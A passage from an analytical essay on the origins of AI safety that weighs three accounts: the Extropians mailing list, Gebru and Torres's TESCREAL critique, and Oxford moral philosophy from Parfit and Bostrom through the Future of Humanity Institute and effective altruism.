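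Yudkowsky admits in these posts that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. One reader remembered most of the change as happening about a year earlier. But the older documents fit the outline of his account. The 1998 exchange confirms where he started, and *Creating Friendly AI* confirms that he was working on safety by 2001. It took him about four years to accept what Bostrom had told him in 1998, that a superintelligence need not be moral.

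### Outgrowth or break?

There is a good case that AI safety grew out of Extropian optimism. Yudkowsky's concern began as an addition to a plan for building superintelligence, and the institute kept that plan long after 2002. From 2007 its official mission was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to support research on it. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build such an AI, was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and the institute gave his OpenCog project a grant. The institute did not add improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology to its mission until 2010.

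But Yudkowsky did give up a central Extropian belief. He still thought that superintelligence was possible and would transform the world, but no longer believed that this would turn out well unless someone first solved a very hard problem. He and his old friends disagreed strongly at the 2026 reunion, where Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, remarked that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned". Max More, who had founded the Extropian movement, stressed that ageing is killing everyone alive and that general AI might stop it, so not using it is also a risk. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply.

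Bostrom was warning about AI in 1996 and founded a transhumanist association two years later, apparently seeing no conflict between the two. They can be compatible, since people who expect technology to make the future wonderful have more reason than most to fear losing that future. So although Yudkowsky's story is the best documented, it is a poor guide to how everyone on the list came to worry about AI.

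### The community Ahmed and colleagues studied

While Evans follows people forward from the 1990s, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) started with the AI safety community of the early 2020s in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They studied the social, intellectual and organisational practices by which members create and maintain the community. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, alongside a study of how alignment specialists do their jobs.

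*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the research as an ethnography, a study based on observing how a group behaves. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four "sites" of the community's activity:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The same community has shaped the student's reading, career and view of the problem.

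Ahmed and colleagues conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives it a lasting voice in debates about AI. It was also helped by money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund paid for many of its projects in 2022. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

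*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws a warning about monoculture from the study, since members rely heavily on trust and reputation and a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. As a remedy, it proposes a code under which researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the related concern that, by building an intellectual world outside the universities, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but may also have lost some of its strengths.

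The choice of sites probably makes the community look more unified than the field as a whole, because forums, career advice and prizes bring together people who already share an outlook. An engineer who works on the reliability of machine learning but never visits the forums would be easy to miss.

The study is also weak evidence for an Extropian origin. Ahmed and colleagues date the community's rise to the early 2000s and trace the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* draws on their work and traces the culture further back, to cybernetics and transhumanism. But observing how people recruit and publish in the 2020s cannot establish that older connection.

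### What membership can establish

The founding of the Singularity Institute is well documented, so the claim about who built the first organisation does not depend on counting Extropians. People who make the larger claim, that AI safety inherited its ideas or values from the Extropians mailing list, often rely on a set of familiar names, eight of which are in the table.

| Person | Earlier affiliation | Early work on AI risk | What is known |
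|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians list, by 1996 | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | At first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropians list, 1995; World Transhumanist Association, 1998 | Posts to the list, September 1996 | Had studied AI at university before joining |
| Robin Hanson | Extropians list, 1991 | Replies to Bostrom, September 1996 | Had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA; doubted that one machine would get far ahead |
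| Anders Sandberg | Extropians list, by the late 1990s | Papers on the singularity at Bostrom's Oxford institute | Went from the list into academic research |
| Eric Drexler | Foresight Institute, 1986 | *Engines of Creation*, 1986 | Wrote about dangerous thinking machines before the Extropians existed |
| Shane Legg | Commenter on Yudkowsky's blog posts, 2008 | Doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, 2008 | An AI researcher, later a co-founder of DeepMind |
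| Ben Goertzel | Extropians and SL4 lists, by the early 2000s | Proposal for an "AI nanny", 2012 | Mainly wanted to build general AI |
| Wei Dai | Extropians list, 1990s | Decision theory on LessWrong, 2009 | Already known for a design for digital money |

Several of these people were interested in AI before they got involved with the Extropians, so the list may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. Yudkowsky traced his conversion to a page in a book by Vernor Vinge. To show that the list changed what people believed, a historian would need a case in which an argument there persuaded someone. Bostrom did not persuade Yudkowsky in their 1998 exchange, which is an obvious place to look for such a case.

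Legg's link to the community is easy to overstate. His comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* show that he read Yudkowsky's blog and argued with him there, but they are hardly evidence of shared values. Legg thought that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer to solve than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race.

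Membership of the list is even weaker evidence of motive. Subscribers wanted longer lives, private money or smaller government, and those who discussed AI risk disagreed about whether it was real. Peter Thiel posted to the list, and so did Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Its members also included Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, three of the people most often suspected of inventing Bitcoin. Evans traces cryptocurrency to the list, and the same method would trace WikiLeaks to it too. These projects are so different that we can infer little about the values of any one of them from their common source. A critic also cannot infer the attitudes of the whole list from a racist email that Bostrom sent to it in 1996.

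The names in such tables are also not a fair sample, because writers choose people who are already known for their work on AI. A better test would count how many of the people who published on catastrophic AI risk before, say, 2005 had belonged to these networks. The people checked would include Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who published a widely read warning in *Wired* in 2000. A second test could count how many subscribers to the Extropians' list ever worked on AI risk. If few did, belonging to the list would explain much less than the table suggests.

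## The ideology account: the TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It discusses many of the same people as the subculture account but addresses different questions. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI and why people want to build it.

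Torres had spent years as a longtermist before turning against the movement. Gebru had worked on AI ethics at Google, and says the company fired her for raising concerns. In a 2023 public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they said the acronym began as a way to save space. Whenever they mentioned Nick Bostrom, for example, they had to list his links to all seven movements, and they had to give similar lists for other people.

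In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) says the TESCREAL argument draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

### The argument in steps

1. The seven movements in the acronym share people, institutions and aims. Their members attend the same conferences and take money from the same donors. They hope for a future in which technology ends ageing and "posthumans" spread through space.
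2. The movements descend from one another. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are versions of transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Transhumanists started Rationalism, Rationalism shaped effective altruism, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism.
3. This shared worldview supplied the reason for building AGI, because a superintelligent machine looks like the most direct route to that future.
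4. "Doomers", who expect such a machine to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible, are two wings of the same worldview. They disagree mainly about the probability of disaster.
5. The language of safety helps developers to evade accountability. A company that claims to be protecting humanity from a future machine draws attention away from the harm its products do now.

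Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should stop trying to build a machine that can do everything and instead build well-defined, testable systems.

### One movement or seven?

In the June 2023 Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the seven movements to towns that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them. The essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. It later defines the term as "anyone who’s linked to more than one of these ideologies", and gives examples including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, Sam Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

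The looser definition covers many people. Someone who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities has links to two of the movements, but may not want to live forever or want anyone to build AGI. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell would also count, though he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute.

This definition also makes the overlap between the movements hard to test. If a TESCREAList is anyone with links to more than one of them, every TESCREAList will have more than one link, even if the movements are mostly separate. A fairer test would take the members of one movement, such as everyone who has pledged money through an effective altruist group, and count how many belong to the others. Gebru and Torres concentrate on leading figures, who tend to know one another in any field.

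It is also unclear what belief the seven share. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru suggested that Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism need not involve transhumanism, but that all the movements try to maximise some kind of utility. Torres replied that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian, though utilitarianism has been very influential in these movements. Gebru seems right about transhumanism and Torres about utilitarianism, so neither belief defines the bundle.

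James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, go further in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They call the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They were still disputing the acronym on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* in July 2025. Hughes's own politics illustrate the objection, since he is a transhumanist but also a social democrat, and his view of the state is incompatible with that of the libertarian Extropians.

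"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, since Gebru and Torres rely largely on things that people said and did openly. The objection that the movements have incompatible tenets is better, but it counts only against calling them one ideology, not against the claim that they share an origin. Protestant churches also share an origin and contradict each other.

The early branches of the family tree are well documented, but its account of effective altruism has problems. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics, and the dates do not fit this very well. GiveWell opened in 2007, two years before LessWrong, and the first effective altruists at Oxford were mainly concerned with global poverty. The two groups later mixed a great deal, so effective altruism looks more like a movement that merged with rationalism than one that descended from it.

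Cosmism is the oddest member of the TESCREAL bundle. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists but has never met one. Gebru did not know what cosmism was until she began reading Goertzel for the paper.

### Why build a general machine?

That reading convinced Gebru that the link between AGI and the older movements was direct. Goertzel had co-edited an early book on AGI in 2007 and had written a cosmist manifesto in which he looked forward to a new phase of human evolution. She concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. Torres makes the same connection in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*: once AGI became superintelligent, humanity could leave the "paradise-engineering" to it. Torres takes that phrase from Bostrom.

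The history of the AI companies is better evidence for the TESCREAL argument than a manifesto, which is evidence mainly about its author. DeepMind took early money from Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Musk. After Google bought it in 2014, Musk and Altman helped start OpenAI, which promised to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried. Gebru sees a cycle in which alarm about one company's plans leads to the founding of another. Profit alone does not explain this very well, at least at the beginning, because few investors thought there was money in AGI when DeepMind opened in 2010.

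Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, and says that ideology is the other part of the explanation. But profit alone may now be enough. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. A company could work towards that target without any view about posthumans. The ideology therefore explains who started the race better than why so many others joined. A full explanation would also have to cover Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which are trying to build AGI too.

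*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related criticism that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is, when people in the field don't even agree on what AGI means.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objected in 2026 that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. An obvious example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name. More than thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*, the workshop's organisers hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about omitted strands.

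Gebru had given a better answer in the 2023 conversation. She said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning (the method behind today's AI), had worked for decades outside the TESCREAL bundle, and that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI then brought researchers like them together with people inside it. In this account, the movements supplied ambition and early money, while the methods came from elsewhere. This is more plausible than the claim in Torres's reference entry that the AGI race "emerged out of" the TESCREAL movement, and it leaves room for the strands Lazar found missing.

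### Doomers and accelerationists

Torres's chief examples of the two wings are Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. Andreessen thinks this very unlikely and calls the development of AI a moral obligation. Torres places moderates between them, such as the Future of Life Institute, which called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

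For a time, Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", next to "AI accelerationist". This is some evidence that he recognised his own views in the description, though he may just have enjoyed annoying his critics. It is not evidence of whether the people he disagrees with hold those views too.

Andreessen's argument for developing AI quickly does not depend on the whole bundle either. He wrote in 2023 that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that slowing it down would therefore be a form of murder. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) interprets this as a longtermist obligation. But someone who cared nothing for the far future could make the same argument, because people die in car crashes every day.

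Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, accepts part of the claim about the two wings. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. The label can therefore be useful to an outsider who comes across either man's writing.

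Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and still reject transhumanism. Torres allows that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but adds that the most influential figures often do. This is a fair reason to examine those figures, but it does not justify attributing their beliefs to everyone else.

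Brennan's comparison also suggests a limit to what the shared premises can explain. A voter cannot choose between the two American parties by knowing that both believe in elections. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen may have read the same science fiction, but Yudkowsky wants an international ban and Andreessen wants no delay at all, so a government would have to decide between them on other grounds.

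Torres believes the worldview is dangerous because it could justify almost anything. If trillions of people may live in a future utopia, then harm to people alive today can seem minor compared with the loss of that future. Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI and answered that enough should survive to form a viable population.

Brennan replies that people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon and do not think the risk is tiny, so their case does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. This is persuasive, because someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone now alive has reason enough to act without counting future people. Brennan's defence of Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war is less persuasive. Governments have made similar calculations since 1945, but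 that does not show they were right to do so.

Gebru and Torres also liken the worldview to a religion in which AGI is either a god or a demon and the frozen dead await resurrection. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds by tracing the critics' language to Christian debates of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the coming of God's kingdom. Such parallels are easy to find in any movement that hopes for a much better world, so they do little to show that these seven movements in particular belong together.

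### What the account claims about AI safety

Most of the argument concerns people who want to build AGI. Its historical claim about AI safety, which Torres makes in the 2023 essay, is that longtermists pioneered the field because a safe AGI would make it much more likely that all those future people will exist.

Whether the claim is true depends on who counts as a longtermist. The word dates only from 2017, but Torres applies it to people who were working on existential risk before then, which makes the claim true almost by definition. If longtermists are only those motivated by the vast number of future lives, the claim fits the best-documented early case badly, because Yudkowsky's first step towards safety, in 2000, came from thinking about people already alive.

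The claim about how companies use the language of safety is separate and easier to check. Jaiswal reports that, according to Gebru and Torres, developers escape blame in two ways. First, describing a system as if it were a person shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. Second, presenting AGI as a safety problem lets the companies building it call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they release unsafe products and gain power.

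Gebru gave several examples in 2023. Workers in Kenya filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, and one said he lost his family because of the state he was in after five months of the work. OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then said it might have to leave the European Union when regulation came there. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and started his own AI company in the same year. When an interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru's concerns, he ranked them far below his own.

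The OpenAI and Musk examples support the charge quite well, because in each case public alarm accompanied conduct that served the company or its owner. Hinton's remark is different because he was saying which danger he thought was worse, and he may be wrong about that without helping anyone evade anything. The charge also fits advocates of an AGI ban very poorly, since a company that hopes to build AGI gains little from a campaign to outlaw it.

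Gebru and Torres do not say that everyone working on AGI shares the ideology. Silva and Oduro, who apply the argument to the whole safety movement, argue that the threat of apocalypse drives adherents of the TESCREAL bundle to develop AGI first rather than stopping them. They also argue that the movement's way of assessing catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. The claim about developing AGI first fits the founders of some AI companies, but it is hard to apply to a university researcher with no plans to build AGI.

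*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a way to keep the criticism without condemning the whole field. It uses the philosophical distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a conception of it, which fills in the details and which other people may reject. AI safety is a concept in this sense, and the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of it, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history and of whether AGI is desirable. A critic can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe, as Gebru and Torres do when they ask developers to put people's safety first.

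### Systems that someone can test

Their proposal starts from the ordinary engineering rule that to test a product, an engineer has to know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it. A developer who says that a system can do any task gives testers nothing definite to check and does not tell users what to avoid. Gebru and Torres therefore call such systems "unscoped" and regard them as inherently unsafe. The huge datasets used to train them add to the problem, because developers are less likely to document or understand what the data contain.

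OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". No one could write a complete test of whether a system meets that definition.

In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Gebru gives Te Hiku Media in New Zealand as an example of the alternative. It gathers recordings to help revive the Māori language, and people are glad to contribute because they know the purpose. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work had to serve the Māori people first. Gebru has also proposed rules that would require large companies to disclose their training data, ask people for consent before using their work, and treat their own workers better. She thinks existing regulators could enforce much of this.

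The case for well-defined systems is the strongest part of the paper because it doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism. An engineer could accept it without having heard of the Extropians.

The argument for well-defined systems is still incomplete, because a narrow purpose does not make a system harmless. Gebru's own examples of harm include face recognition that leads to false accusations of crime, and software that was supposed to detect writing by ChatGPT but led teachers to accuse honest students. Both have well-defined tasks, which makes their failures easier to detect, but someone still has to run the tests and act on the results. A general model can also be tested for particular uses and dangers, though passing those tests is little evidence that it is safe in uses nobody thought of.

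Torres personally calls for much more than the paper does. Brennan quotes Torres's call to slow or halt technological innovation, and asks what would then happen to premature babies and others who depend on technology to survive. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which Brennan doubts anyone could enforce without at least the threat of force. These are good objections to Torres's views, but they don't apply to the paper's proposal for testable systems.

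### Other critics of Silicon Valley

Writers described a Silicon Valley ideology long before anyone coined the term TESCREAL. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that the region had combined the counterculture's love of personal freedom with free-market economics. Believers in this ideology expected technology to liberate individuals and make slow political institutions unnecessary. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that public money had paid for much of the technology.

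Barbrook and Cameron's description fits the Extropians and Andreessen very well, but not people who want governments to restrict AI by treaty. The TESCREAL label can cover both groups because it doesn't depend on their attitude to the state, which was central to Barbrook and Cameron's description.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) connects the Californian ideology to present-day accelerationism and transhumanism. The doctrine is the belief that technology-driven change is progress and that technology solves problems better than anything else can. Longtermism can either reinforce this doctrine by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's future or supply objections based on existential risk. This claim is more careful than the one about two wings because it treats opposition to AGI as real.

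Several books published in 2025 brought such criticism to a wider public. In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues that plans for space colonies, uploaded minds and runaway superintelligence are scientifically implausible and suit the billionaires who promote them. He spends much of the book on whether the predictions could come true, a question that the ancestry of the ideas cannot settle. His doubts about superintelligence are the most vulnerable to new developments, since AI has improved a great deal since he wrote. *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats doomers and enthusiasts as sharing the same basic outlook, as Gebru and Torres do. Its support for their argument is not very independent, because Bender has written with Gebru and Hanna works at Gebru's institute.

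Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, ask why the technology billionaires Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos all favour the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist. They argue that the utopia in those novels serves to excuse social disruption and authoritarian politics in the present. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* sorts political thought by its attitude to technology instead of by left and right, and finds that cybernetics influenced both the enthusiasts and their opponents. Cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science, therefore belongs to the history of techno-utopian politics as well as the history of warnings about machines.

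## The philosophy account: Oxford ethics and existential risk

In 1996 Nick Bostrom wondered whether people should let a superior machine annihilate them. This is a question in moral philosophy, and the answer depends partly on how bad human extinction would be, which a few academic philosophers had been studying since the Cold War. According to the philosophy account, their arguments made AI risk a moral priority, and this happened mainly at Oxford.

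### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit, of All Souls College, Oxford, was one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time, according to *Derek Parfit*, a British Academy memoir (Dancy, 2020). At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, a book about rationality and personal identity, Parfit (1984) compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone.

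Parfit asked which is the bigger step down, from peace to the first war or from the first war to the second. He thought most people would choose the first step. They are right if only people already alive count. The world had a little under five billion people in 1984, so the first war would kill about 4.7 billion and the second fewer than 50 million more. Parfit, however, believed the second step was "very much greater".

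His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history lasted a day, five thousand years of civilisation would take up less than half a second. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the rest of that history could still happen.

The argument requires several premises. The survivors have to recover, because if the last 1% slowly die out, the two wars have nearly the same outcome. The long future has to be worth having, and its value must not shrink just because it is far away. The most disputed premise is that it is a loss if people who would have lived are never born, even though nobody is there to suffer that loss.

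Parfit had come to think that morality could not be only about harm to particular people. In his 1983 essay *The Further Future*, he imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. The riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. That seems a bad choice. But over two centuries an energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and concluded that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. In a later talk, he said he had hoped everyone would accept that such effects were just as bad, but not everyone did.

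The energy example does not settle the question of extinction, because someone can agree that we should leave our successors in a good state, whoever they turn out to be, and still see no duty to make sure that there are any. The principle that we should produce the largest total of happiness does cover extinction. But it led Parfit to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than many billions of people with very good lives. He wanted a theory that avoided this conclusion and solved the non-identity problem, but admitted that he had failed to find one, so he had no general theory to explain the judgment about the two wars of which he was confident.

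Parfit pointed out that people could accept his comparison for different reasons, without having to be utilitarians. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had when he called the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and would regret losing the achievements of future centuries.

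### Singer's duty and Leslie's doomsday

Parfit's comparison is about how bad extinction would be, and someone could accept it without feeling obliged to act. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) had already argued for a demanding duty: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care.

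Singer argued that anyone passing a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, since muddy clothes matter much less than a death. He thought the duty was no weaker if the child was ten thousand miles away, or if millions of other people could help and did nothing. Giving to famine relief was therefore a duty, and people who spent the money on fashionable clothes were acting wrongly. He accepted that, with the world as it was, people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

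Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. But Singer was writing about people already alive. Applying his principle to extinction also requires treating distance in time like distance in space, and counting the absence of future people as bad. Parfit had a view on whether that absence is bad, but no full theory.

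John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, discussed AI as one possible cause of extinction. His book *The End of the World* came out in March 1996, six months before Bostrom's posts to the Extropians. In *The end is nigh*, an article announcing the book, Leslie (1996) wrote that he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, after considering dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and the loss of the ozone layer. He then raised it to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised.

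The argument starts from the fact that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, our place in its history is fairly ordinary. If it survives for a very long time, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do. Evidence supports whichever hypothesis made it more likely, so our position supports an early end. On these figures, our position is a thousand times more likely if the end is near, which would raise a 5% risk to about 98%. Leslie raised his own estimate much less, from 5% to 40%. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) mentions a weaker form of the argument that allows for the world probably being indeterministic. Readers who reject the argument altogether are left with his original 5%.

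Leslie thought that computers were the main threat in the near future, because they helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might fail catastrophically. People working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century, and several had suggested it might be good if computers replaced everyone. Leslie answered that even very intelligent computers might not be conscious, in which case they would not have lives worth living. He took the prediction from AI researchers and added an ethical objection to welcoming it.

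Leslie also complained about his own profession. Many philosophers held that people who never exist cannot have a right to be born, and so saw no tragedy in extinction. He called such doctrines a further threat to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Ten years earlier, McMahan (1986) had found the debate about nuclear deterrence too narrow because it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Some academic ethicists did argue for taking extinction seriously, but they did not think most of their colleagues were interested.

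### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named the subject and listed its dangers. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%, and complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. Among the ways humanity could come to a sudden end, he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem we gave it.

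In "Astronomical Waste", published the following year, Bostrom worked out what a utilitarian should conclude from the size of the possible future. He first argued that if people could eventually settle other galaxies, every year of delay loses lives that could have been lived there. He quoted an estimate of 10^46 lives lost per century.

This sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion:

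1. Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation would last a billion years, and that each year of it would have the same value.
2. Delaying it by one year loses one year's value.
3. An existential catastrophe loses all billion years.
4. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point therefore saves, on average, a hundredth of a billion years, which is ten million years.

A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years to make survival one percentage point more likely. The number of people cancels out, so the result does not depend on the figure of 10^46. It assumes that the future will be very long and that someone knows how to reduce the risk by a percentage point, but the arithmetic does not show how to do so.

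The same method gives great weight to tiny probabilities, which is part of what worries Torres. Under it, reducing the risk by one in a billion would be worth a year of the spacefaring civilisation. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had treated avoiding existential disaster as a rule of thumb and allowed for other moral objectives. But he had also argued for attacking, as a last resort, a country that went ahead with dangerous nanotechnology and refused regulation.

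"Astronomical Waste" reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who count only people who already exist. They have a reason to speed up technological development, because those people may die before they can benefit from it.

### Oxford's institute for the future

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest donation it had ever received. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the money went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to employ a few people for three years. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians, lodged in Parfit's house.

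AI was not yet the institute's main subject. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one topic among several. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew too long and became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years, about a decade after the Singularity Institute took up the problem.

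FHI then had a lot of influence for its size. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence*, and Musk gave FHI money. Two researchers who had spent time there, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, later helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality. She thought it was a mistake to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives help produce all of them.

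Oxford's philosophy faculty housed FHI, but the two did not get on. FHI grew larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff irritated the university by using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. They complained that it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant into their account. In late 2020 the university stopped FHI from hiring.

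FHI's reputation suffered further when Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in 2022, and again in January 2023, when Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him it did not consider him a racist. In March 2024 a university IT worker told an FHI researcher that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer, and the institute closed on 16 April.

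Oxford's statement about the closure gave no specific reason. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The closure is weak evidence about whether FHI was right about AI. But it casts some doubt on the claim that AI safety came out of Oxford philosophy, because the philosophers seem to have had little enthusiasm for the institute.

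### How effective altruism came to AI

Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy, was one of FHI's early researchers. Singer's drowning child argument had persuaded him to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. He looked for the most cost-effective charities and found that they treated neglected diseases in poor countries. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch, and they talked about giving for five hours. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

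One founder of effective altruism was working at an institute that studied catastrophes while he campaigned against poverty. Ough says the movement became concerned with the long-term future as AI and other technologies advanced. In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, in which he estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. After the worst of the pandemic, FHI moved into the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

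The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in the late 2010s and employed MacAskill, gave longtermism a more conventional academic defence. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves cited "Astronomical Waste" and argued that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a focus by 2016, so the institute came too late to explain the movement's turn to AI.

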